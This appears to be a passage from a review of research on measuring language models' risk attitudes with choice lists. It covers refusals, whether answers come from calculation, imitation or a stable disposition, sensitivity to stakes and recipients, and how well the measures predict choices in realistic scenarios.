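Both repairs assume that the refused calls would have produced the same mix of choices as the answered ones. If the model mostly refused when it would otherwise have chosen the gamble, the remaining answers would overstate its caution within that order as well. In the example, when the gamble is listed first, its true share could be anywhere from 8% (if every refusal replaced a sure choice) to 97% (if every refusal replaced a gamble). The average over both orders could then be anywhere from 19% to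 64%, so the researcher could not tell which option the model prefers in that row.

Counting refusals as cautious choices is no better, because a refusal rejects the sure option along with the gamble. The introduction to the benchmark paper describes Opus 5.5 as showing "more extreme risk aversion" because of its refusals, but the paper's own analysis suggests the model was reacting to the wording, since its refusal rate depended so heavily on the order of the options. The researchers left Opus 5.5 out of their comparison of risk attitudes, which avoids the bias. A study that keeps such a model should report refusals as a third outcome for every row and option order.

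The same problem can arise without refusals. Ge and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens and discarded replies that contained no valid choice. They calculated shares for each order separately, so unequal numbers of valid replies would not have given any order extra weight. But replies cut off before a choice would still be missing, and replies that would have ended in a particular choice may be more likely to run that long.

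### A stable preference or a stable procedure

A model that gives the same answers in every order and wording may have a stable attitude to risk, or it may just be calculating expected values and choosing the larger. Of the seven commercial models Ge and colleagues compared, those that barely reacted to option order were also the closest to maximising expected value. The three models that were almost unaffected by the 37 rewordings of the token gamble were also close to risk-neutral.

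A certainty equivalent of 8 tokens for that gamble, in every order, wording and language, would be better evidence of an attitude to risk, because calculating the expected value gives 10. But the model might still be following a simple rule, such as accepting any sure amount worth at least 80% of the expected value. On a list of sure amounts, this rule and a risk preference would produce identical answers. They could differ in a decision without stated odds, because the rule needs odds to calculate an expected value.

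## Calculation, imitation or preference as the source of the answer

A model that makes six safe choices on the Holt–Laury list may have a risk-averse preference, or it may be imitating a pattern in its training data, where people usually make five or six safe choices. A model that makes four may have calculated the expected values and chosen the larger one in each row. One switching row isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so researchers have to change the list or the prompt and see whether the model switches at a different row.

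### What each explanation predicts

Calculation here means working out the expected values and choosing the larger. Imitation means reproducing what the training text, or the prompt, reports about people's choices. A disposition toward risk is a tendency to avoid or accept spread that the model carries from one gamble to the next. The predictions differ as follows:

| Change | Calculation | Imitation | Disposition |
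|---|---|---|---|
| The top payoff on the Holt–Laury list rises from $3.85 to $6.00 | Safe choices fall from 4 to 2 | Still 5 or 6, if the model recalls the published result | With σ = 0.5, safe choices fall from 6 to 4 |
| The model gets room to reason | Closer to expected value | No particular change | Fewer slips, same switching row |
| The prompt says that other people took more risk | No change | More risk | No change |
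| A story surrounds the same numbers | No change | Closer to what people do in such situations | A change only if the story alters what the payoffs are worth |

With a top payoff of $6.00, the risky option has the higher expected value once the chance of winning that payoff passes 27%, so a model that calculates expected values switches to it at row 3. A chooser with σ = 0.5 needs a chance of about 48% and switches at row 5.

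Imitation can be subtler than recalling one result. A model may have learned from many texts roughly how cautious people are. It would then adjust to new payoffs much as people do, and its answers would look like a disposition of its own. Telling it that other people took more risk might still help distinguish imitation from such a disposition.

### What models wrote when they gave up expected value

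Calculation could explain why older GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the rows together or explained their thinking first. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest it also explains why newer models answer more steadily.

The results show that a model can be steady without maximising expected value. Models were cautious in scenarios where a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, but variations in the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three scenarios where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity. A model that follows a rule such as "never risk the bridge" can produce answers as steady as one that calculates expected value.

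To find out why models chose as they did, Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. The models chose between a sure outcome and a gamble in realistic scenarios, such as managing a pension fund, and in a version of the token gamble that involved money. The researchers collected all 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, plus a sample of those in which it chose the higher. Two judge models from other developers, Qwen3.7-Max and Inkling, classified the reasoning. The researchers gave the judges the question, the reply, the choice and the expected values, but did not tell them which model had written the reply.

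Mikaelson and colleagues accepted a classification only if the judges agreed well beyond chance. They measured this with Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges would agree on 50% of replies by guessing and actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.8. The researchers required at least 0.61, and the classifications of the departures scored between 0.66 and 0.95. A third model reviewed the disagreements, and the majority decided the classification.

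Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies in which they chose the option with the lower one. Arithmetic mistakes explained at most 5% of these choices for any model outside the GLM family, and up to 11% within it. The older models mostly made these choices because of something in the scenario. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 gave such reasons in a larger share of their replies than any of their successors did. Newer models also ignored the scenario more often when they chose the option with the higher expected value. For GPT, the share of these replies that ignored it rose from 35% to 93%.

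Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models did not learn to calculate expected value but became more likely to act on it. The evidence for this is weakest for OpenAI's models, which have the best-documented trend toward neutrality. GPT-4o stated an expected value in only 52% of its departures. Across all replies, the share that stated one rose from 54% for GPT-4o to 94% for GPT-5.6, so more frequent calculation may explain part of the trend in OpenAI's models.

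Even correct calculations can lead to different switching rows. In 82 replies, models calculated something other than the plain expected value, usually for a pension fund with an even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year for ten years. The average annual return is 7%. If the money compounds, however, the average final value is

0.5 × 1.12^10 + 0.5 × 1.02^10 = 2.16

times the investment, which equals a steady return of 8.0% a year. The geometric mean of the two growth rates, another figure that models used, is 6.9%. On a list of sure returns, a model could switch at any of these three values without making an arithmetic mistake. A researcher who took 7% as neutral would call the model that switched at 8% risk-seeking.

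Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning may also not have caused the choice. A model might state the expected value because such questions usually call for it, or choose an option first and then write reasons that fit. The judges could classify only the written reasons. One test would be to change the stated expected value partway through a reply and let the model continue. If its choice followed the altered number, the calculation probably affected it. All the coded replies came from choices with a story or a consequence attached, so they don't show how the models handle a bare list.

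### Two currencies worth the same

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested imitation by describing people's choices in the prompt. They invented two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, that exchange one to one. The prompt said that people still preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. The model then chose between a sure payment and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Both outcomes are worth the same, so the lottery involves no financial risk.

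The sure payment was 10, 8 or 5 in either currency. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran the test on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, with 100 runs per model for each direction of the reported preference. At 10, where following the reported preference cost nothing, 37.5% of runs followed it, taking the payment only when it came in the favoured currency. At 5, 17.0% of runs still followed it, although doing so cost half the money.

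In a second experiment, the prompt included the example that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would choose the same, so the example isn't evidence that people like Tenits more. The models still favoured the Tenit about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a preference for the chosen currency in every run. However, the prompt also included the statement that "people tend to treat them differently", which encourages this inference. A person who believed that statement would also look for a preference in the examples.

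A third experiment comes closer to a choice list. The model could accept or reject six coin tosses, each of which won $6 or lost an amount between $2 and $7. Beforehand it read about a fictitious experiment in which people were either loss-averse or gain-seeking. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated loss aversion, λ, by dividing $6 by the largest loss the model accepted, dividing $6 by the smallest loss it rejected, and averaging the two results. Their formula gives these values:

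| Largest loss accepted | Smallest loss rejected | λ |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $4 | 1.75 |
| $4 | $5 | 1.35 |
| $5 | $6 | 1.10 |
| $6 | $7 | 0.93 |

In the loss-averse report, half of the people accepted a possible loss of $3 and most rejected $4. After reading it, Qwen2.5-72B averaged a λ of 1.74, almost exactly the value it would get by copying those people's choices. GPT-4o's λ moved less, to between 1.22 and 1.26. The number of people the report described, 43 or 10,583, made no significant difference.

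The gain-seeking report is less informative. Most people in it accepted losses up to $6 and rejected $7, as a risk-neutral chooser might, since accepting and rejecting the gamble to win or lose $6 have the same expected value. Qwen's λ of 0.93 to 0.94 therefore fits both copying and calculation. This tie also affects the fourth experiment, in which GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09 without reading a report. Yechiam and Tarabeih treat this as slight loss aversion, but a model that calculated perfectly and refused the tied gamble would score 1.10.

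In that experiment, GPT-4o's λ rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion in people. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, which is close to an instruction to imitate. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, instead summarised well-known findings about human mistakes with gambles and told twelve models to avoid those mistakes. The share of answers they classed as rational was about 29 percentage points lower than with a prompt that only told the models to act as rational investors. The models may have copied the described behaviour despite the instruction, though Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information simply interfered with their answers.

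GPT-4o imitated people less when it saw the gambles together. When it answered all six coin tosses in one reply, the reports about people changed its choices only at the tie, where copying people does not lower the expected payoff. A full choice list may therefore reveal less imitation than separate prompts, at least in models of that generation.

### Whether models know the published lists

In the currency and coin-toss experiments, the prompt included the human behaviour. Imitation could explain answers to a published list only if the model had learned in training how people answered that list or similar questions.

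*Machine Spirits* (2026) reports a direct test of whether models recognized a published experiment on price bubbles in asset markets. The researchers showed models the instructions and asked where they came from. o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 all named the right paper and its authors, but none knew how high the bubble had risen. They generally guessed 100 to 300, and the actual peak was close to 1,000.

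Nobody appears to have published such a test for the Holt–Laury list or the three lists that Tanaka and colleagues used in Vietnam. A model may well recognise the Holt–Laury list, which economists have used for more than twenty years. The asset-market result suggests that it could do so without being able to give people's average of 5.2 safe choices. A researcher should therefore ask the model separately for the list's source and for people's average answer, then check whether its own choices on the list are closer to the average it gave than to its choices on a list with new payoffs.

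Some experimenters try to avoid the problem. Ge and colleagues used gambles that resemble classic ones without duplicating them. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) relies partly on a dataset that contains no human certainty equivalents, so a model could not recall them. These precautions work best against memory of specific questions and answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of knowledge tests, distinguishes memory of exact wording from knowledge spread across many texts. Rewording a question counters the first, but only new material can detect the second.

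*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) applies that idea to classic psychology experiments by comparing the textbook version of each with a version that has the same structure but invented content. One effect depended on the textbook label, another appeared with or without it, and a third never appeared. A result for one published experiment therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, so each choice list has to be checked separately.

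Choosing like people on average doesn't prove imitation either. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models that learned from experience chose about as people did overall, but mainly because they reacted strongly to the latest outcomes. In the betting task from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, all five models distorted probabilities more than people did and adjusted their bets less when the odds changed, which simply copying average human behaviour wouldn't produce.

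### The case for a disposition

Models differ clearly even on gambles without a story. On Mikaelson and colleagues' even-odds money gambles, GPT-5.6 Sol was practically neutral, while Kimi K3 scored between 0.34 and 0.40 and GLM-5.2 between 0.16 and 0.34, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the differences, because calculating the expected value of an even-odds gamble takes only one addition and one division. The models were presumably also trained on many of the same texts about human choices, so the differences may well come from later stages of training, which could give a model a lasting tendency toward caution.

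GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick were also more cautious on these gambles than their predecessors, so newer models don't necessarily become risk-neutral. No single σ describes GLM-5.2, and any disposition it has depends on the stakes. Its score fell from about 0.34 to below 0.20 as the expected value rose from $4 to $200, whereas a chooser with a constant σ would score the same at both stakes.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues for stable attitudes using three tasks, which six models and 100 people completed. Comparing tasks is sensible because a disposition should show up in more than one kind of question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines fifteen instruments, including price lists, because no single instrument can identify all the preference parameters. It estimates preferences and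 decision errors together.

Claude Opus 5 departed most noticeably from expected value. It was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, whereas most other models were nearly always close to risk-neutral. It was more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios than in its answers to bare gambles, and less cautious in none.

The largest shift came in the autonomy question that Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. When the sure option was 14 unreviewed decisions out of 100, Opus 5 wrote that the gamble had an expected value of about 45, then chose the sure 14. It explained that human oversight catches its errors and that a framework that might contain errors is unreliable. When the sure option was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also calculated 45, and both took the gamble.

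This looks like a preference, but not necessarily one about risk. If Opus 5 sees no value in extra autonomy, or would prefer less of it, it loses nothing by giving up the higher expected number. A risk-neutral chooser with the same view of autonomy would make the same choice. A researcher could check by offering a choice between 14 and 45 independent decisions, both guaranteed. A model that still chose 14 would be expressing a view about autonomy, and its choice in the gamble would not be evidence of its attitude to risk.

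The pension fund case avoids this difficulty because a higher return is plainly better. Opus 5 wrote that the gamble averaged 7% but still chose a certain 6%. The reasons it gave were that the fund has fixed obligations to retired teachers and that a shortfall would hurt people who can't recover from it. A person who doesn't particularly dislike risk could make the same choice for a pension fund, so the choice may reflect a judgment about the fund more than Opus 5's general attitude to risk.

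When Opus 5 chose for a person in the plain token gamble, its certainty equivalent was 7.98. A habit in the tied row can't explain a value that far below 10. But the experiment asked the model to estimate what that person would want, so imitating people was part of the task. GLM-5.2's caution on bare gambles is therefore better evidence of a disposition than Opus 5's more extreme choices.

### More human-like or more neutral

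Bini and colleagues' results seem to contradict the trend toward neutrality. They put sixteen questions from psychology experiments to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, and collected 100 replies to each. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. On the preference questions, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give the typical human answer, and 23 points less likely to give the answer that Bini and colleagues class as rational. Larger models also gave rational answers less often than smaller ones of the same generation. But on the belief questions, newer and larger models gave more rational answers.

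Only three of the preference questions resemble a choice list. They test how people treat gains and losses, how strongly they dislike losses and how they weigh probabilities. The others cover how people group decisions, dislike of unknown odds and patience. Among the four models that Bini and colleagues use as benchmarks (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B), most answers were human-like in 5 of 12 cases on the three gamble questions and in 10 of 12 on the rest. The contrast with a neutral expected-value chooser is therefore weaker for gambles than in the overall figures.

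The question about gains and losses can't show whether a model is risk-neutral. In one version, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both versions leave the model with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. These options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral model could choose either one in each version. Bini and colleagues classify choosing the sure option both times as rational, and choosing the sure gain but gambling on the loss as human-like.

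GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair of answers in all 100 replies. Random choice would produce that pair about a quarter of the time, so the wording of gains and losses clearly affected the models. But the pair had no lower expected value than the alternatives, and the models might have chosen differently if it had. They may also have recalled the standard answer, since the question comes from one of the best-known papers in behavioural economics.

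The reply format gave calculation little chance as well, because the models had to fill in their choice before a short explanation.

The two studies also cover mostly different periods. Bini and colleagues' newest models are from 2024, roughly when Mikaelson and colleagues' comparisons begin. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made models more human-like, and Ge and colleagues later found that models trained in mathematical reasoning were closer to maximising expected value. Both could be true if models first became more human-like and then more risk-neutral.

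A modified version of the question about gains and losses could test this on models from both periods. The sure gain in the first version and the sure loss in the second would each be $450 instead of $500. A model that calculates would gamble for the gain and accept the sure loss. A model that follows the human pattern would take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, giving up $50 in expected value each time. Varying the sure amount further in both directions would turn each version into a choice list and show, in dollars, how much the wording affects the model's choices.

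## Whether the switching row predicts choices elsewhere

People care about a language model's switching row mainly because they hope it predicts how the model would handle other decisions, such as managing a pension fund or booking a restaurant. Economists have long tried to predict people's choices in the same way, with limited success.

### People who completed several tasks

In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 people spent a day on six tasks with real money at stake, one of them the Holt–Laury list. If attitudes to risk are stable, the people who take the most risk on the list should also take the most in the other tasks. A rank correlation measures this, with 1 for an identical ordering of people and 0 for no relation:

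| Other task | Rank correlation with the Holt–Laury list |
|---|---|
| 56 pairs of gambles | 0.34 |
| Gambles that adjusted to earlier answers | 0.21 |
| Gambles drawn as black and white marbles | 0.15 |
| Pumping up balloons that may burst | 0.08 |
| Turning over cards until a losing one appears | 0.06 |

Even at a correlation of 0.34, a person's rank on the list accounts for only about 12% of the variation in their rank on the other task. The share of people who counted as risk-seeking also varied, from nobody in the balloon task to 24% on the Holt–Laury list and 79% in the card task. Only 13% of people stayed on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tasks, compared with the 9% expected if the results were randomly shuffled. Correcting for measurement error changed little.

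These tasks differ in more than their stakes; the balloon task, for example, doesn't state the odds. Holzmeister and Stefan chose four tasks that were each worth about €12 to a risk-neutral person and gave all four to 198 students in Innsbruck. Two were choice lists: the Holt–Laury list and the list that compares rising sure amounts with an even chance of €15 or €5. In the third, students collected boxes worth €0.50 each from a set of 100, knowing that one box held a "bomb" that would destroy their earnings. In the fourth, they picked one of six options, which ranged from a certain €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing.

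The correlations in the paper's table range from 0.22 to 0.37, although its text gives a slightly lower range. The two choice lists correlated at 0.24, while the Holt–Laury list and the bomb task correlated at 0.37, so sharing a list format did not make two measures agree especially well.

Holzmeister and Stefan also checked how often the σ intervals from two tasks overlapped. On average, a student's intervals overlapped in 2.8 of the six pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who chose at random. In another simulation, they drew each answer at random from the real students' answers to that task, independently of the other tasks, so no underlying risk attitude linked the answers. The pattern of overlaps looked much like the real one.

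The students seem to have known that they were taking different risks. After each task, they saw their decision again and rated its riskiness from 1 to 7, and the ratings were significantly related to the risk they had taken. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that such choices shouldn't automatically count as inconsistent, because people may want to take more risk in one task than in another. The ratings are weaker evidence of intention than of awareness, since students gave them after choosing. Even if the students did change their risk-taking deliberately, that wouldn't make the change easier to predict from a list.

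### Self-descriptions, investments and questionnaires

Researchers can also test whether language models that look cautious on one measure look cautious on another. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models to classify themselves as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They then asked how much of $10 each model would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the investment or losing it. Models that described themselves as more risk-loving invested more, including when the stakes were multiplied by 10 and by 50.

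The asset has an expected gain of zero, so a risk-averse investor with the usual utility function should invest nothing, whatever the value of σ, while a risk-neutral one could invest any amount. A model that invests $4 may be more cautious than one that invests $8, but neither amount can be converted into a σ. The result at higher stakes also concerns differences between models, so every model could still be investing a smaller share when more money is involved.

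Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether training could shift several measures together. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The version trained on all three classified itself as risk-averse in 98% of replies, while the original mostly gave the risk-neutral answer. The fine-tuned version also invested less and put more money into Treasury notes instead of a stock fund. Instructions to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

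The shift also appeared in a task that involved no gamble. The models read transcripts of company earnings calls and scored how much each company was likely to invest. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the version trained on all three qualities. The drop may reflect general caution, but a model that had learned to avoid committing itself would produce similar scores. The evidence also comes from a single small, older model.

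Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared a questionnaire with choices between lotteries. They used six small open models, including two pairs from before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The questionnaire has 13 questions from personal finance, and a higher total means more willingness to take risks. The last column shows how often the best-fitting utility function predicted a model's choices in new lotteries:

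| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before tuning | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after tuning | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60% |

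With a neutral prompt, all six models scored in the questionnaire's "average" band, and instruction tuning lowered their scores only a little. Tuning had a much larger effect on how much the scores changed with the prompt. For Llama, the gap between scores under the cautious and aggressive prompts grew from 10 points to 27.

The models differed far more clearly in their lottery choices. Different utility functions fitted different models, and for DeepSeek's model even the best one predicted only 60% of choices, when guessing between two options would get about half right. A function that predicts new lotteries of the same kind this poorly is unlikely to predict other kinds of decisions.

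Wang and colleagues describe the models with average scores as risk-neutral, but an average score on the questionnaire means something close to ordinary human caution. The neutral point on a choice list comes from expected value instead. One question on the questionnaire offers $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so a risk-neutral model would choose the last option, which earns the highest score for risk-taking.

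### From ten dollars to ten million

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether a result at low stakes holds at high ones. Their gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which rose from $10 to $10 million. At each level, they compared the gamble with 41 sure amounts, each in its own prompt, and ran every prompt 50 times. Each prompt included the gamble's expected value and a request for reasoning before the answer.

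The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the expected value. The last column converts the percentages into approximate values of σ:

| Model | Gap at $10 | Gap at $10 million | σ at the two stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 and 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 and 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 and 1.1 |
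| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% | 0 and 0.6 |

All four models became more cautious as the stakes rose, so no single σ describes any of them. Two of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had barely reacted to rewording in the token experiment. A model's answer can therefore stay the same when a question is reworded and still poorly predict its answer when the sums are larger.

GPT-5.6 Sol would accept about $9.2 million for certain in place of a $10 million gamble, giving up $800,000 in expected value. A fund manager who tested it on $10 gambles would not expect this, because it is risk-neutral at those stakes.

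Holt and Laury's participants also became more cautious at high stakes, but mainly when the money was real. The models showed a similar pattern with imaginary money. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human behaviour described in their training data, or that later training makes them more cautious when a decision has larger consequences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

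Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B were far from risk-neutral in the paper's separate set of bare money gambles, even though they stayed within 4% of neutrality at every stakes level and looked like the most predictable of the six models. Llama valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at only about $123, and Qwen chose the sure amount in every row when the gamble could pay nothing. One possible reason for the difference is that the stakes prompt printed the expected value, so a weaker model only had to compare two numbers.

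### Choosing for someone else

In the token experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues also changed who would receive the payoff. The model chose for itself, for a person or for another AI system, and in the last two cases it had to estimate what that recipient would prefer. Five of nine models responded to the change. These are their certainty equivalents for an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
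|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

All five models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. For Kimi, the difference was almost two rows. It usually chose the gamble over a sure 8 or 9 tokens for itself, but took the sure amount for a person. Someone who predicted Kimi's advice to a client from its choices for itself would get those rows wrong.

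People tend to be risk-averse, so an assistant has reason to be more careful when choosing for them, and the change isn't necessarily a flaw. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B didn't reliably choose differently for different recipients. This makes their choices easier to predict but could make the models worse at representing a cautious client.

### Giving the tokens a consequence

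In a second phase, the prompt explained what the final number of tokens would determine. For an AI system, more tokens meant either more processors for future tasks or stronger steering of its later replies toward helpful and aligned behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10.

Of the 42 usable comparisons with the original versions, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them toward the sure amount. Most shifts were smaller than one row. The largest shifts came from Claude Opus 5, whose certainty equivalent fell by 1.06 tokens when steering applied to itself and by 1.18 when it applied to another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to any of the consequences.

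A small shift can still involve giving up expected value. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell by 0.67 tokens from 9.10 when a person's tokens were worth money. The tied row can't account for this drop, so Gemini must have chosen the sure amount more often in rows where the gamble had the higher expected value.

The effects of the two changes did roughly add up. Gemini moved 0.39 tokens toward caution when it chose for a person and another 0.67 when the tokens became money. Switching directly from its own tokens to a person's money moved it 1.06 tokens, exactly the sum. For the other models with usable results, the sum matched to within one row. A researcher might be able to measure some effects separately and add them up, but the experiment tested this with only one gamble, and the effects might not add up at higher stakes.

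### Adding a story to the gamble

To test predictions more directly, Mikaelson and colleagues measured each model on 16 bare money gambles with different expected values and spreads. They used the answers to estimate where the model would switch on any gamble within that range. They then compared this estimate with its choices in eight versions of the token gamble and 13 realistic scenarios about subjects such as crops, medical treatment and an AI system's access to tools.

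Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear departure from its bare-gamble estimate in any context, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each showed one only in the pension fund context. The list seems to have predicted these four models' choices well, but assuming that they would choose the higher expected value would have worked nearly as well, because they were close to risk-neutral in most cases.

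The estimates failed where a model departed further from neutrality, as Claude Opus 5 did in many of the scenarios. For the even chance of 80 or 10 unreviewed decisions, the estimate from its bare-gamble answers was a switch at about 40 decisions, but it actually switched at close to 10. The estimates for Llama 4 Maverick erred in the other direction, overstating its caution. It was cautious with bare dollar gambles but nearly neutral in almost every scenario.

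Context changed the result in 65 of 131 usable cases for seven older models and in 43 of 141 for their successors, so the older models were harder to predict. Still, no model in the newer group was clearly risk-averse in one case and clearly risk-seeking in another. People in the Basel and Berlin experiment often switched between the two, though their six tasks differed from one another much more than the models' cases did.

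Even a perfectly stable σ would not give a unique prediction for the pension fund, because the returns compound. Suppose a chooser with σ = 5 considers the ten-year gamble on 12% or 2% a year. Applied to the final sum, this σ gives a certainty equivalent of

(0.5 × (1.12^10)^−4 + 0.5 × (1.02^10)^−4)^(−1/4) = 1.44

times the investment, or about 3.7% a year. Applied to one year's growth, it gives

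(0.5 × 1.12^−4 + 0.5 × 1.02^−4)^(−1/4) = 1.064

or 6.4%. If the alternative is a certain 5%, the first calculation favours the safe fund and the second favours the risky one. Opus 5 gave both answers to that offer in different replies. A σ from a list of one-off payments doesn't tell a researcher which calculation to use.

### Written choices and later behaviour

Most of these comparisons are between written choices. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent that can use tools and carry out tasks. They cite *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama and colleagues, 2026) and *Alignment Revisited* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with such behaviour.

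That evidence is about preferences in general. If a model said it preferred one charity to another but worked equally hard for both, that would be a reason to doubt its stated preference, but it wouldn't measure the model's attitude to risk, because neither charity involves a gamble. Ouyang and colleagues' investment questions do concern risk, but the model only names an amount and never has to manage the investment.

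A direct test would require the model to choose whether to gamble and then act on that choice. One of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios offers a basic toolkit that completes 71% of tasks, or an advanced one that will complete either 92% or 50%. A researcher could build both toolkits and let the model choose one before starting real work. Varying the basic toolkit's success rate from 50% to 92% would produce a choice list with real consequences. The researcher could then compare the switching row from this list with the one from the written version.

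The test would also have to account for the model's goal. If a project fails unless at least 80% of tasks succeed, the advanced toolkit is the only sensible choice, even for a cautious model, because the basic toolkit is certain to deliver only 71%. If 60% is enough, the basic toolkit is safer and the project loses nothing by using it. Switching at a different point in the real task would therefore show a change in risk attitude only if the value of each completed task stayed the same.

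### What an imaginary payoff is worth

Money poses a similar problem. A model usually can't spend its winnings and doesn't need money to keep running. Its training data also contain many descriptions of how people handle financial risk. Mikaelson and colleagues introduced tokens partly to avoid these associations. But if tokens have no use outside the game, a model has no reason to prefer more of them, except an assumption that a higher score is better.

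The difficulty of separating curvature from probability weighting also returns here, because a choice can't reveal by itself whether a model dislikes risk or simply sees little value in additional tokens. Take a gamble that pays 20 tokens with probability p and otherwise nothing. One chooser values tokens by their square root and takes probabilities at face value. Another values every token equally but gives a probability p the weight p². Their certainty equivalents are:

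Diminishing value: (p × √20)² = 20p²
Caution about probability: p² × 20 = 20p²

At even odds, both choosers value the gamble at 5 tokens. They would also give identical answers at any other odds if the worse payoff is zero. The standard σ does not distinguish between the explanations either, because expected utility theory uses the curvature of utility to describe attitudes to risk.

Other payoffs could distinguish these two formulas. With an even chance of 20 or 5 tokens, the first chooser's certainty equivalent is 11.25 and the second's is 8.75. But interpreting the difference still requires assuming the shape of the value function or the weighting function. For a pension, a researcher might use outside information about how much extra income helps retired people, but nothing comparable exists for tokens.

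The problem is smaller when a model maximises the expected number of tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of risk neutrality, provided there is no reason to think that each additional token is worth more than the last. For real goods, however, maximising the expected amount may ignore that each extra unit can matter less. In one reply to the pension scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a certain 5.5% because extra money matters less once retired people have met their basic needs. That choice may maximise expected wellbeing even though it gives up expected money.

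A user may not need to know whether money means anything to a model. Many people ask chatbots for advice, and a written question about a hypothetical payoff is close to that use. If someone wants to know whether a model will recommend a $40,000 settlement over an even chance of $100,000 or nothing, it is enough that the model's answers to test questions predict its answer to this one.

To predict a model's advice about legal settlements, the test questions should resemble the real ones. The list should describe a person's settlement, use sums of the same size and include facts such as whether the person can afford to lose. A model's answers about its own tokens would be a poor substitute, especially for Kimi K3 or Claude Opus 5. Real users also rarely know that their chance of winning is exactly 50%. A model that estimates a 35% chance of winning $100,000 would put the expected value of going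 to court at $35,000, and could recommend settling for more than that without being risk-averse.
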